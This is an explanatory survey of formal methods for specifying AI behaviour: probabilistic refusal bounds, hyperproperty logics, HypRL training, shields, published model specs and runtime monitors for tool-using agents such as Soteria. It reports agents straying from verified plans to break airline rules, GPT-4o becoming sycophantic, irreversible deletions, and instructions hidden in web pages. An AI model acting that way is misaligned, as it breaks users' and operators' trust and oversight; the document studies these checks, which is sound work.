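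A scheduler assigns a probability to each available action in an MDP, given the history so far. A memoryless scheduler uses only the current state, and a deterministic one always puts all the probability on a single action. Combining an MDP with a scheduler gives a Markov chain, in which every event has a definite probability.

In the earlier example, policy P may refuse or help with the harmful requests H1 and H2. P is an MDP rather than a scheduler, because it attaches no probabilities to its options. Its schedulers include Q, which always helps; S, which refuses both harmful requests; and a policy that refuses H1 in 70% of cases.

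A scheduler must choose without knowing later random outcomes. In the two-door example, if the policy chooses a side and a fair coin then decides which door opens, every run still has a safe witness, but no scheduler is safe with probability above 0.5.

### A minimum probability of refusal

If an assistant gives one answer to each request, requirement 3 ("some run on this request refuses") means that each harmful request has a refusal probability above zero. Requirement 1 ("every run on this request refuses") means that the probability is one. Under plain sampling every probability lies strictly between these values, so the useful requirements set a threshold in between:

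∀s. harmful(s) → Pr(F refuse(s)) ≥ 0.999

Here s is a state in which a request has just arrived, and Pr(F refuse(s)) is the probability that a run starting in s refuses at some point. The formula has only one state variable and requires no witness, and whether it holds for one request doesn't depend on any other request. Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probability bounds to CTL, could express this long before anyone studied probabilistic hyperproperties.

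The threshold should reflect how many attempts people can make. To keep the chance of any non-refusal in 1,000 independent attempts below 1%, the model must refuse each attempt with probability of about 0.99999.

The requirement must hold from every harmful request, so a high average refusal rate is not enough to meet it. Suppose the assistant always refuses 999 of 1,000 equally common harmful requests and never refuses the other. It refuses 99.9% of harmful requests, but fails the requirement because its probability of refusing that one request is zero.

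In a longer task, the bound can apply at every point where a harmful request is pending:

AG (harmful → Pr(X refuse) ≥ 0.999)

This rules out an agent that has already committed itself to complying, just as the strategy formula for "able to refuse" did.

### When probabilities have to be compared

A developer may want an assistant to refuse a request equally often however the user words it. This requirement relates the runs that start from one wording to the runs that start from another. Erika Ábrahám and Borzoo Bonakdarpour introduced a logic for such comparisons, HyperPCTL, in 2018. A typical formula is:

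∀s ∀s′. (init(s) ∧ init(s′)) → Pr(F a(s)) = Pr(F a(s′))

The formula means that the system is equally likely to reach a state labelled a from any two starting states s and s′. If the starting states differ only in a secret, an observer cannot learn anything about the secret by counting how often a occurs.

For paraphrases, exact equality is too strict, so the formula should allow a small difference:

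∀s ∀s′. paraphrase(s, s′) → |Pr(F refuse(s)) − Pr(F refuse(s′))| ≤ 0.01

This comparison can't replace a minimum refusal rate, because Q passes the comparison by never refusing anything. It also adds nothing for requests that meet the 0.999 bound, because their refusal rates can differ by at most 0.001. The comparison is most useful for borderline requests, where a developer has no refusal rate in mind but doesn't want the answer to depend on the wording.

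For rare events, a limit on the difference between two probabilities can miss a large change in risk. If one wording draws a harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and another once in 1,000, the probabilities differ by less than 0.001, although the risk is a hundred times higher with the second. A limit on the ratio would detect this. *Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking for Relational Reachability* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2025) allows such limits, for example that one probability must be at least twice another under every scheduler.

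Equal probabilities also don't guarantee equal answers. If an assistant refuses each of two wordings of a request half the time, its refusal rates are equal, but two independent answers disagree half the time. Rewarding matching answers would push the assistant towards always refusing or always helping, which equal rates don't require.

### Formulas that quantify over schedulers

In 2020, two groups independently extended these logics to MDPs. Ábrahám, Bartocci and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties with Nondeterminism*, added schedulers to HyperPCTL:

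∀σ ∀s(σ) ∀s′(σ). (init(s) ∧ init(s′)) → Pr(F a(s)) = Pr(F a(s′))

This means that whatever scheduler σ settles the open choices, the probability of reaching *a* is the same from any two starting states. In one of the paper's examples, a system holds a secret number and offers two actions, only one of which makes the probabilities of the public results depend on the secret. The formula is therefore false, but it would be true with "some scheduler" in place of "every scheduler", because a scheduler can always choose the action that doesn't leak the secret.

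The other logic, PHL, comes from Dimitrova, Finkbeiner and Torfah, in *Probabilistic Hyperproperties of Markov Decision Processes*. It quantifies over runs as well as schedulers. One of its formulas concerns two robots in a warehouse that may be heading for the same place:

∀σ₁ ∀σ₂. (∀π₁:σ₁ ∀π₂:σ₂. G (move₁(π₁) ↔ move₁(π₂))) → Pr(F (goal₁(σ₁) ∧ ¬goal₂(σ₁))) − Pr(F (goal₁(σ₂) ∧ ¬goal₂(σ₂))) ≤ ε

Each scheduler is a joint plan for both robots, and π₁:σ₁ is a run that can occur under σ₁. The formula means that for any two joint plans in which robot 1 makes the same moves, robot 1's chance of reaching the goal while robot 2 is elsewhere differs by at most ε. Under this condition, robot 2 can't interfere much with robot 1, whatever it does.

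A trained policy is one fixed scheduler, so "There is a scheduler that refuses with probability 0.999" means that somebody could build such a policy. This is true of any MDP in which refusal is an available action, even if the policy in use is Q. "Every scheduler refuses with probability 0.999" covers all policies that developers could use in place of Q, but it is false if the software would carry out a harmful action.

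To make a claim about the trained policy, an engineer has to put its probabilities into the model and leave only other parties' choices open. The schedulers then represent the choices of users, attackers or other machines. "For every scheduler, the assistant refuses with probability at least 0.999" means that this bound holds whatever the user says next, while "for some scheduler" means only that a cooperative user can get the assistant to refuse with that probability.

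### What algorithms can decide

Both groups proved that no algorithm can check every formula of their logics on MDPs. An ordinary probability bound is much easier to check. One can confirm that a probability stays below 0.5 under every scheduler by finding the highest probability any scheduler can achieve. Some memoryless deterministic scheduler achieves this maximum, and a finite MDP has only finitely many such schedulers.

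Comparisons can depend on schedulers whose probabilities lie between the minimum and maximum. Ábrahám and colleagues give an example that amounts to a system that can stay or leave at each step. A memoryless scheduler eventually leaves with probability 0 if it never chooses to leave, and with probability 1 if it has any positive chance of leaving at each step. To leave with probability 0.5, a scheduler has to toss a coin at the first step and remember the result. An algorithm that examines only memoryless schedulers would wrongly report that 0.5 is impossible.

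Checking becomes possible if the quantifiers range over fewer schedulers. Ábrahám and colleagues prove that, for memoryless deterministic schedulers, checking a HyperPCTL formula is NP-complete in the number of states if the formula has one "there is a scheduler" and coNP-complete if it has one "for every scheduler". Every known algorithm for such problems takes exponential time in the worst case. A model with two actions in each of 140 states has about 10⁴² memoryless deterministic schedulers. Dimitrova and colleagues make checking decidable for PHL by allowing only deterministic schedulers with a fixed amount of memory.

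These restrictions exclude policies that sample, because a deterministic scheduler can't represent a model that refuses in 70% of cases. Ruling out memory does no harm if the state already contains the whole context, as it does for a language model. If the policy is fixed and no other choices are open, the system is a Markov chain and no scheduler quantifier is needed. HyperPCTL can be checked on any finite Markov chain, so for a language model the obstacle is again the number of states.

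Dimitrova and colleagues also handle some formulas over schedulers with unlimited memory, using two incomplete procedures. To prove a claim about all pairs of schedulers, they replace each pair with a single scheduler that sees both executions. If the claim holds for these better informed schedulers, it also holds for separate ones. To refute a claim, they generate pairs of schedulers with limited memory and compute the resulting probabilities until they find a counterexample or run out of candidates.

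The first tools could solve only small cases. Ábrahám and colleagues checked models with 7 to 140 states. The smallest took 0.9 seconds and the largest about 85 minutes. A model with only 20 states took almost 17 hours in its hardest version, where the tool found a way to simulate a six-sided die with a fair coin. This is a true "some scheduler" question because a designer wants to build the result. Dimitrova and colleagues found violations of the warehouse formula, with ε = 0.25, in models with up to 625 states. The largest took just under three minutes, but a model with three robots and only 36 states took more than nine minutes.

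### Faster comparisons in 2025 and 2026

Gerlach and colleagues made much larger models manageable by restricting the formulas instead of the schedulers. Their formulas compare weighted sums of probabilities, such as the probabilities of reaching A and reaching B. To check that these differ by at most ε under every scheduler, their method works as follows:

1. It gives a reward of 1 the first time a run reaches A, and −1 the first time it reaches B.
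2. The average total reward is then Pr(F A) − Pr(F B).
3. It computes the highest and lowest average reward that any scheduler can achieve, which is a standard problem with fast algorithms.
4. The requirement holds if both values lie between −ε and ε.

The same two values determine whether some scheduler makes the probabilities equal. If zero lies between them, a scheduler can toss a coin at the start to choose between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring schedulers, with the coin weighted so that the average reward is zero.

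Allowing more schedulers makes the problem easier. Comparing two probabilities takes polynomial time if schedulers may use memory and randomness, whereas finding a memoryless deterministic scheduler that makes them exactly equal is NP-complete. When a formula involves many events, the problem is PSPACE-hard in general, and the algorithm takes time exponential in the number of events. The running time is polynomial if that number is fixed, or if the system stops once any of the events has occurred.

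One of Gerlach and colleagues' examples is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin. You toss the coin twice and, if the results differ, use the first one. Otherwise you start again. This is exactly fair if the bias never changes, but in their version the scheduler chooses a new bias between 59% and 61% before each toss. With their tool, they find that some schedulers make one outcome more likely than the other, but that the two probabilities always stay within 5 percentage points of each other. In the worst case, they are about 52.1% and 47.9%.

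A longer paper, *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs* (Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues, 2026), adds events that recur forever and requirements that combine several comparisons. In one test, a robot crosses a grid where a janitor may get in its way, and the janitor's behaviour must hardly affect the robot's chance of arriving. On a laptop, the paper's tool solved versions with about 8 million states in under a minute. HyperPAYNT, an older tool for a broader class of formulas, exceeded the one-hour limit on versions with about a million states. On a security test with 60,012 states, HyperPAYNT took 18 minutes and the new tool took less than a second.

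The difficulty depends on more than the number of states. A version of the coin problem with about 250,000 states exceeded the time limit because its many loops make the calculation converge slowly. The 2025 paper excludes formulas that mix "for every scheduler" with "there is a scheduler", so its speed-up doesn't extend to forall-exists requirements over schedulers.

### Checking probabilities by sampling

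Statistical model checking estimates probabilities from sampled runs and gives a verdict with a stated level of confidence. Ábrahám and colleagues suggest using it for larger systems, and Dimitrova and colleagues mention an existing method for HyperPCTL*, an extension of HyperPCTL. Sampling does not require listing a system's states, so it also suits language models.

For a single request, the 3/n bound means that about 3,000 refusals without an exception support the 0.999 threshold with 95% confidence. A test plan that allows one exception needs about 4,700 samples.

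Comparing two wordings takes more samples. A tester can show that the difference between two refusal rates is small, but no number of samples can confirm that the rates are exactly equal. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 22,000 samples per wording are enough to estimate both rates to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence in the two estimates together, which gives the difference to within two points. Comparing rare events by their ratio takes even more samples. If a harmful answer appears once in 100,000 attempts, a tester needs about ten million samples to see 100 of them.

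As with other tests, the results cover only the requests that someone has tried.

### Training on a formula

Ordinary reinforcement learning can train for the refusal bound. If a developer gives a reward of 1 for each refusal of a harmful request and 0 for anything else, the average reward is the probability of refusal, so training that raises the average reward also raises this probability. Since the bound applies to each request separately, the developer also has to give extra weight to the requests that the policy refuses least often.

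A forall-exists formula gives no such reward, because a single run neither satisfies nor violates it. *HYPRL* (Hsu, Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2025) proposes a way to derive one. Its framework, HypRL, takes a HyperLTL formula and an MDP whose probabilities the learner doesn't know.

HypRL first removes the existential quantifier. The formula ∀π ∃π′. φ(π, π′) is true exactly when there is a function f that gives a suitable witness for every run:

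∃f ∀π. φ(π, f(π))

Logicians call f a Skolem function. It is much like the player's strategy in the games used for proofs, except that a Skolem function's choice of witness can depend on the whole of π. HypRL represents f by a neural network that chooses the witness's next action from what has happened on π so far. Because the network's choice can't depend on the rest of π, it may fail to find a witness even where one exists.

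The next step replaces "true" and "false" with a number, called the robustness score, which measures how close the runs are to satisfying the formula:

| Part of the formula | Score |
|---|---|
| distance < c | c − distance |
| not φ | the score of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ and ψ | the lower of the two scores |
| φ or ψ | the higher of the two scores |
| always φ | the lowest score of φ at any step |
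| eventually φ | the highest score of φ at any step |

Suppose two robots must each reach a goal without colliding. Hsu and colleagues score each goal as 1 minus the robot's distance from it, and collision avoidance as the distance between the robots minus 1. If the robots never come closer than two squares to each other, collision avoidance scores 1. If robot 1 reaches its goal, that goal also scores 1. If robot 2 gets no closer than three squares to its goal, that goal scores −2. The whole formula gets the lowest of these scores, −2, so the learner can improve it only by bringing robot 2 closer to its goal.

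Finally, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm uses the score of the runs so far as its reward at each step. HypRL learns a separate policy for each run in the formula. Hsu and colleagues wrote the scoring functions for their experiments by hand, following these rules.

Graepler, Monmege and Talbot, in *Reasoning About Quality in Hyperproperties*, also give HyperLTL formulas a numerical value, between 0 and 1, but theirs describes the whole system. "There is a run" takes the highest value over all runs (strictly, the supremum), and "for every run" takes the lowest (the infimum). The value of a forall-exists formula is therefore found by scoring each run with its best witness and taking the lowest score. For large classes of formulas, an algorithm can compare this value with a threshold, but the computation grows as a tower of exponentials whose height increases with the number of switches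 between the two quantifiers. HypRL avoids this computation by scoring only the runs it samples, so its scores don't cover the others.

### Treasure, wildfire and grid worlds

The treasure task adapts Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test with a submarine. Hsu and colleagues split the job between a treasure collector and a driver. In their description, however the collector maximises the treasure, the driver must have a safe route out within a time limit. Their formula is less demanding. It requires the collector to reach the treasures in order, the driver to stay under a maximum number of steps, and the two to stay together, but it has no condition about an exit, so a policy could satisfy it without leaving.

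HypRL usually collected more treasure than the same learning algorithms with a conventional reward. It raised the total from 3.22 to 23.97 with PPO in one comparison, and from 1.45 to 4.43 with DQN in another. The results for speed were less consistent. After 500 training episodes, PPO with HypRL took 72 steps on average to collect treasure worth more than 30, while plain PPO took 268. After 1,000 episodes, PPO with HypRL took 184 steps and plain PPO took 40.

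In the wildfire task, a firefighter must put out three fires and a medic must reach two victims, one of them in a burning square. The firefighter and medic must stay less than three squares apart, and the medic may not enter a burning square until the firefighter has put out the fire there. The formula requires that for every run of the firefighter there is a run of the medic that meets these conditions.

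On a three-by-three grid, the firefighter needed 19 steps on average with HypRL and 33 with the conventional reward. The medic needed 144 steps instead of 787. Even with HypRL, the policies are still far from optimal, since the firefighter's shortest route takes four moves.

On a five-by-five grid, the medic needed about 8,060 steps with HypRL, while agents trained with the conventional reward in the main comparison did not save the victims within the 10,000-step limit. However, the appendix reports another conventional reward under which both agents finished sooner than with HypRL. The firefighter took 31 steps instead of 60, and the medic took about 7,060. Hsu and colleagues left this reward out of the main comparison because it did worse on the small grid. HypRL did keep the agents closer together, an average of 2.1 squares apart compared with 4.2 under the conventional reward in the main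 comparison. The omitted reward kept them no closer than that conventional reward did.

The grid worlds test whether two agents can reach their goals without colliding. Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL to a shield, a program that blocks unsafe actions. All three versions in the table use the same learning algorithm, CQ-learning.

| Map | Plain: steps | Plain: collisions | Shield: steps | Shield: collisions | HypRL: steps | HypRL: collisions |
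|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISR | 27.95 | 0.19 | 17.4 | 0 | 7.58 | 0.25 |
| Pentagon | 36.46 | 0.28 | 75.2 | 0 | 11.90 | 0.53 |
| SUNY | 11.99 | 0.01 | 11.50 | 0 | 12.48 | 0 |
| MIT | 41.28 | 0.20 | 33.46 | 0 | 23.20 | 0 |

On ISR and Pentagon, HypRL was much faster than the shielded agents but still had collisions, although its formula forbids them. On both, it averaged more collisions than the plain algorithm, but its counts varied so much between training runs that the difference may be due to chance.

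These results provide little evidence about the existential quantifier. CQ-learning first trains each agent separately, and for this phase Hsu and colleagues replaced the forall-exists formula with one that has only "for all" quantifiers. They used the original formula once the algorithm began to consider both agents together.

### What the trained policies achieve

The wildfire formula would be false if "for every run of the firefighter" meant every path through the grid, because the firefighter could stand still and the fires would then keep burning whatever the medic did. HypRL trains both the firefighter and the medic, choosing their policies to maximise the same score. This produces policies that work well together, which is closer to "there are two policies whose runs satisfy the conditions". The approach is useful for designing a team, but it doesn't guarantee that the medic could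 cope with a different firefighter.

Hsu and colleagues appeal to a minimax argument in their optimality proof, where each agent prepares for the worst the others could do, but their stated objective maximises over all the policies together. To test the "for every run" requirement, one could train the medic and then pair it with firefighters it has never met, or with a firefighter trained to make it fail.

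Separate policies cause another problem for requirement 3. HypRL could train one policy for the run π and another for the refusing run π′. The policy for π′ would learn to refuse, while the policy for π could keep helping with every harmful request. The witness π′ must come from the same system as π, but here it comes from a different policy. If the developer deployed the policy for π, users would get Q.

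A high score also does not mean that the formula holds. Hsu and colleagues prove that an optimal network gives optimal policies, but training may not find an optimal network, and even the best policy may satisfy the formula only some of the time. Maximising the average score can also favour the wrong policy. Suppose a run satisfies the formula if its score is positive and violates it if its score is negative. One policy scores 0.5 on every run, so it never violates the formula. Another scores 1 on 90% of runs and −1 on the rest, so it violates the formula in one run out of ten. The second policy has the higher average, 0.8, so a learner that maximises the average would choose it.

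The policies therefore still need checking after training. Sampling can estimate how often the learned pair satisfies the conditions, and this estimate measures success better than the score does.

### Shields

A shield checks each action before the agent carries it out. Unlike a reward, it doesn't depend on what the agent has learned, so it works from the first training episode. It prevented all collisions on the four maps, although on Pentagon the agents needed twice as many steps as they did with the plain algorithm.

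Hsu and colleagues say existing shields handle only formulas whose quantifiers are all "for all". Like the action filters discussed earlier, a shield that only blocks actions removes runs, so it cannot add a missing witness. A shield that replaces a blocked action with a refusal makes the combined system refuse, but the refusal comes from the shield rather than the policy.

A shield can still keep a safe option open when engineers have an accurate model. For the robot in the corridor, the shield would block every move out of W, the set of states from which the robot can reach its charging dock. The policy could meanwhile learn by any method, including HypRL. Hsu and colleagues compared HypRL with shields but did not combine them.

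There is no equally simple model of harm for an assistant. A shield for it would need a program that recognises harmful answers before the user sees them, and any harmful answer the program missed would still get through.

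## What do specifications for language models and their agents ask for?

Developers' published specifications for language models mostly state what a model should do on every run, or leave the decision to the model's judgement. They seldom require that an option such as refusal remain available. The clauses that can be read as forall-exists properties concern privacy and users' control over the model. Formal rules for agents often have the form "for every action there is an earlier check", but these are trace properties, because the action and the check belong to the same run.

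### Rules, defaults and judgement

AI developers around the world now publish descriptions of how their models should behave, but there is little independent guidance on writing them, according to *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* (Kembery, Lambert and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI calls its description the Model Spec and revised it on 29 October 2026. Anthropic's counterpart for its model Claude is a constitution, which it replaced with a new version in January 2026.

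Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, describes OpenAI's Model Spec as a set of principles and rules of action, and contrasts it with the emphasis on character and virtue in Anthropic's constitution. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says that the constitution explains Anthropic's intentions and the reasons behind them. But OpenAI also relies on judgement. According to its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, one aim of the revision is for models to handle situations their instructions don't explicitly address.

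Every instruction in OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a level of authority. In the 2025 version, nobody can override "root" rules, users can override some defaults by explicit instruction, and context alone can override a guideline. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly lifts the guideline against swearing. Mowshowitz finds this hierarchy fundamentally unchanged in the October 2026 version. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are still defaults, with firm limits only where people need protection.

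The table sorts some of OpenAI's clauses by what they demand.

| Clause | What it demands |
|---|---|
| Never help anyone create biological weapons | An outcome on every run |
| Ask before paying a bill if the bank details have changed | An outcome on every run where the condition holds |
| Avoid swearing, unless the context calls for it | A default outcome |
| Offer a safer alternative when one is needed | Judgement |
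| Default to inaction if two root rules conflict | An outcome, which presupposes that inaction is possible |

The second clause comes from an example in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (Cornelißen, 2026), in which an agent otherwise pays bills automatically. The clause is a safety property whose "bad thing" is a payment to the new account without asking first. An agent that makes such a payment violates the clause even if it could have asked.

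The fourth clause is hard to formalize because someone has to decide, for each run, whether a safer alternative was needed. The examples in the new Model Spec may not settle this. Mowshowitz objects that many of them have obvious answers and so don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes the same mixture of rules and judgement within the value of minimizing harm. A model must respect firm boundaries, which can be written as rules, and consider foreseeable consequences, which requires judgement.

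### When doing nothing breaks no rule

The fifth clause works only if a safe behaviour always exists. If a model is to fall back on inaction whenever two root rules conflict, inaction must always be possible and must never break a root rule. OpenAI's root rules mostly forbid things, and a model that does nothing cannot break a prohibition. The few "hard constraints" in Anthropic's constitution only forbid actions, so refusing always satisfies all of them. But under the constitution, refusing can still be unsafe in other ways, since an unhelpful answer can do harm.

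Adding a single duty to act could leave a model unable to comply with all the rules at once. Suppose one root rule required the model to warn people in danger, while another forbade it to reveal private information. If the only useful warning contained private information, the model would break the first rule by staying silent and the second by giving the warning. Whoever adds such a duty has to check that the model can still follow all the rules together in every situation it might reach.

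Agents create a similar problem even without new rules. OpenAI warns that some tool calls, such as sending an email or deleting a file, are difficult or impossible to reverse. If an agent stops after deleting the old copy of a database but before writing the new one, the data will be gone. The agent could have stopped safely before the deletion, so a requirement to keep a safe option open has to apply at that point.

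### Between refusing and helping

The assistant in the earlier examples either refuses or helps. OpenAI used to train its models similarly, to comply fully or refuse outright depending on the user's intent (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*). With GPT-5, in August 2025, the company introduced a method that aims for the most helpful answer within safety limits. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of someone who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The person may be planning a celebration or building explosives. A model trained with the new method could explain the general principles but leave out details that would help a bomb-maker.

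This changes what a useful existence requirement would be. "For every run on a harmful request, some run on the same request gives a safe answer" is no stronger than requirement 3 from the earlier example, because a refusal is a safe answer and can serve as the witness. To express OpenAI's aim, one has to add helpfulness:

∀π ∀π′. (same(π, π′) ∧ safe(π′)) → helpfulness(π′) ≤ helpfulness(π)

Together with the rule that every answer is safe, this formula means that the model never gives an answer that is less helpful than another it could have given. Two runs are enough to refute the formula, so it is a 2-safety property. It is far too strict for a model that samples its answers, since some will always be slightly better than others. It may also be too weak, because it compares the model only with itself, so a model that refuses everything in the same words satisfies it.

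### Clauses that compare runs

Some of OpenAI's guidance does compare what a model did with what it would have done otherwise. Cornelißen describes an example from the new section on context, in which a user has told the model that she is pregnant. If she later asks the model to draft a message to her colleagues, the draft must not reveal the pregnancy.

On a narrow reading, the draft may not mention the pregnancy, which is a trace property. But a draft could announce six months' leave from May without giving a reason, and her colleagues might guess. To rule out such inferences, one needs noninterference:

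∀π ∃π′. pregnant(π) → (¬pregnant(π′) ∧ same_task(π, π′) ∧ same_draft(π, π′))

Here pregnant(π) means that the model has information that the user is pregnant on run π. The formula requires that the model could have written the same draft for a user who isn't pregnant. If the user wants to announce her leave, the announcement is part of the task and appears on both runs. The formula is too weak for a model that samples freely, and one would have to compare how likely the draft is in each case.

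Cornelißen also reports the principle that users should never have to wonder whether they would have received a better answer without personalization. The principle concerns two runs on the same question, one in which the model uses its memories and one without them. If the model gives one answer per input, a single pair of runs can show that the model violates the principle. Cornelißen suggests a simpler test, asking the model why it personalized an answer. This tests whether the model can explain itself, but doesn't show what it would have written without the memories.

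A third comparison follows from the chain of command. OpenAI gives tool outputs no authority, so an instruction hidden in a web page should not change what an agent does. One could test this by checking that the agent makes the same tool calls in two runs that differ only in the hidden instruction. The difficulty is separating instructions from information, since the agent should react if the page reports that a flight is full.

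The defaults have the same logical form as recourse for rejected loan applicants. If users can change a default, then for every run on which the model follows it, there must be a run with an additional instruction on which the model behaves differently. OpenAI expresses this as a duty to follow applicable instructions, which is a trace property. Lamport similarly preferred "the customer who presses the button gets the money" to "the customer can get the money". Checking that the alternative runs exist is still worthwhile, because a developer's settings or higher-level rules could cancel every such instruction. The model would then satisfy the duty even though users could not change the default.

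These formulas are interpretations of guidance that OpenAI wrote, with examples, for a model and its readers. OpenAI did not state any of the guidance in a logic for hyperproperties.

### Refusal rates

When developers release a model, they usually publish a report on its tests, called a system card. These reports typically include the rate at which the model answers harmful requests safely and the rate at which it wrongly refuses benign ones, each measured over a set of prompts. Suppose a model gives one answer to each of 1,000 harmful prompts and 1,000 benign ones, and refuses 990 of the harmful prompts and 20 of the benign ones. The ten runs in which it helped with a harmful request refute the claim "every run on a harmful request refuses". They don't show that the model is unable to refuse those ten prompts, because no finite test can show that.

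The two rates together show when a policy meets one requirement in a useless way. Policy R, which refuses everything, would score 100% on harmful prompts but also wrongly refuse every benign one. Neither rate measures whether a safe response exists among those the model could give. Developers have little reason to measure this, since a model that could have refused those ten prompts has still helped with them.

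A refusal rate is hard to interpret when a model can give partial help. A model that replaces refusals with safe partial answers will refuse less often without being less safe, so testers have to judge whether the content of each answer is harmful.

Publishing a specification doesn't ensure that a model follows it. *SpecEval* (2025) cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic, contrary to OpenAI's own specification. Constantin notes that OpenAI admits its models "do not yet fully reflect" the October 2026 version. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that some of its commitments concern training intent and limits on deployment. No collection of runs can show whether the company kept a commitment about what it intended.

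### Options that the software provides

A developer can also build an option into the software around a model. In August 2025, Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end a conversation with a persistently abusive user. The software accepts "end the conversation" as an action, however likely the model is to choose it. The option is therefore part of the state, like the menu of permitted answers discussed earlier, and an engineer can check it in ordinary code.

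OpenAI's message format includes a more basic option, which is to stop. Each assistant message has an "end_turn" field, in which the model indicates whether to stop acting and return control to the application. The format therefore allows an agent to stop after any message.

Another field, "recipient", determines whether a message goes to the user or to a tool. The model usually fills it in, but a developer can fix it with the "tool_choice" setting. If the setting sends the next message to a payment tool, the model can't use that message to tell the user that it refuses. It could only try to refuse through the content it sends to the tool, for instance by leaving out the amount, and the payment software might not recognize this as a refusal. The same model can therefore have a way to refuse in one application but not in another, and testing it in a chat window would not reveal the difference.

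### Events inside one run

Formal rules for agents mostly restrict the order of tool calls. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, present a system that enforces such rules. One of its test settings is an airline's customer service, where the agent may cancel a booking only after checking that the passenger hasn't already flown any part of it. Slightly simplified, the rule is:

∀c ∃c′. c′ ≺ c ∧ booking(c′) = booking(c) ∧ result(c′) = true

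Here c is a call that cancels a booking, c′ is a call that checks for flown flights, and ≺ means "happens before". The result of c′ is "true" if the passenger has flown none of the flights.

Both quantifiers in the rule range over calls in the same run, so it is not a forall-exists hyperproperty, although it looks like one. Anyone with a complete log of a run can check whether that run follows the rule, without knowing what else the agent might have done. The corresponding hyperproperty would be "for every run that cancels a booking, there is a run on the same booking that checks first". The table compares the two for bookings with no flown flights.

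| Agent | An earlier check in the same run | A run that checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Always checks, then cancels | passes | passes |
| Sometimes checks first, sometimes cancels without checking | fails | passes |
| Always cancels without checking | fails | fails |

An airline wants the first requirement, because a check on some other run doesn't protect the booking the agent is about to cancel. For a single booking, the LTL formula is ¬(¬check U cancel), which means the agent never cancels without a successful check first. This is a safety property, because nothing the agent does after an unchecked cancellation can undo the violation. A system that satisfies it therefore still does so after some of its runs are removed.

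The formula sets no limit on how old the check may be. A run complies even if the agent checks in the morning, the passenger flies at noon and the agent cancels in the evening.

Other rules place the witness later. One of He and colleagues' test settings requires an agent that has written a file to read it back afterwards:

∀w ∃r. w ≺ r ∧ file(r) = file(w)

This is still a trace property, but if a run can go on for any length of time, it is a liveness property. A program that blocks forbidden calls can't enforce it, because the agent breaks the rule by finishing without reading the file, not by making any single call.

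A third rule requires the amount of a refund to depend on data from an earlier lookup of the booking. Dependence normally involves comparing runs, since it means that a different price from the lookup would have led to a different refund. Soteria avoids the comparison by recording which tool results contributed to each value, so one run is enough to check the rule. This is another case of adding information to the state. The record can overstate dependence. If a plan multiplied the price by zero and added 50 dollars, the lookup would still be recorded as contributing to the refund, even though the refund would always be 50 dollars.

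As He and colleagues describe them, other tools for agents also check single actions or single runs, and none requires that another run exist. AgentSpec checks a condition when a certain action occurs, Agent Behavioral Contracts checks conditions before actions and throughout a run, and Agent-C adds rules about the order of calls and the flow of data. NeMo Guardrails uses a second language model as the judge. ProbGuard uses a learned Markov chain to estimate whether the current run is heading for a violation.

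### Keeping a way forward

He and colleagues start from a problem that engineers of automated factories would recognize. Blocking a forbidden call prevents a violation, but can leave the agent with no way to finish its task. Soteria therefore has a language model write a plan before the agent calls any tool. The plan is a small program whose states are the steps of the task and whose transitions are tool calls. A conventional program verifier then checks that every path through the plan obeys the rules. It also checks two conditions that He and colleagues call progress:

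- Every state in which the plan does not end is reachable for some possible values of its data.
- In each of these states, at least one exit is open.

The second condition is Σ(s) ⇒ (g₁ ∨ … ∨ gₙ), where Σ(s) describes all the values that the plan's variables can have in state s, and each g is the condition for taking one of the exits. In a plan for cancellations, the agent looks up how many hours have passed since the booking. It cancels the booking if the number is 24 or less, and otherwise goes to a state called "not permitted". If the planner had omitted the second exit, a booking made 26 hours ago would leave the agent stuck, so the verifier would reject the plan.

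Both conditions are existence claims. The first requires some run to reach each state, and serves the same purpose as Wayne's check that a worker process can enter its "Retry" state. The second is an invariant because, as Lamport points out for enabled actions, whether an exit is open depends only on the current state. If a plan has no loops, the second condition also ensures that the agent reaches an end, provided it follows the plan and each tool responds. With loops, it would be weaker than the nonblocking condition for factories, because two states that lead only to each other would satisfy it.

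A plan can end in success or in a state reserved for cases where the agent cannot proceed safely. Each reusable part of a plan must either complete the customer's request or safely deny it. The plan contains an approved way to decline, but the agent cannot choose when to use it. If a booking is 26 hours old, the agent can follow the plan only by denying the request.

### Does an approved route change behaviour?

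In the normal mode, the language model that carries out the plan does not have to follow it. The model sees the remaining steps as a list and chooses each tool call itself. A monitor adds each proposed call to the record of the run so far and blocks the call if it would break a rule. The model can then look at the plan for another way to continue. He and colleagues also offer a stricter mode that permits only the plan's transitions.

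He and colleagues tested these components on 50 airline tasks, adding them one at a time. The first row below comes from their main comparison, where the model had the tools and the written policy but no plan.

| What the agent had | GPT-5.4-mini: tasks without a violation | Gemini 3 Flash: tasks without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and policy only | 64% | 58% |
| An unverified plan | 74% | 54% |
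| A plan checked by the verifier | 80% | 56% |
| The same, built from reusable parts | 80% | 58% |
| The same, with the monitor | 100% | 100% |

Showing the model a rule-abiding route helped GPT-5.4-mini somewhat and made no clear difference to Gemini 3 Flash. Each task is worth two percentage points, and the models attempted each task once, so the small differences mean little. The fourth row, with reusable parts, is more informative. The planner for GPT-5.4-mini produced a fully verified plan at 65 of the 68 turns where it had to plan, with up to eight retries at each. An approved route therefore nearly always existed, but the model often left it and still broke a rule in a fifth of the tasks.

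The 100% in the last row follows from the design, since the monitor blocks any call that would count as a violation. It also holds on untested runs, as long as the rules are right. For each test setting, a language model drafted the formulas and people checked them, which took a few hours. He and colleagues corrected some wrongly encoded rules and added missing ones while auditing the results, so other errors or gaps may remain.

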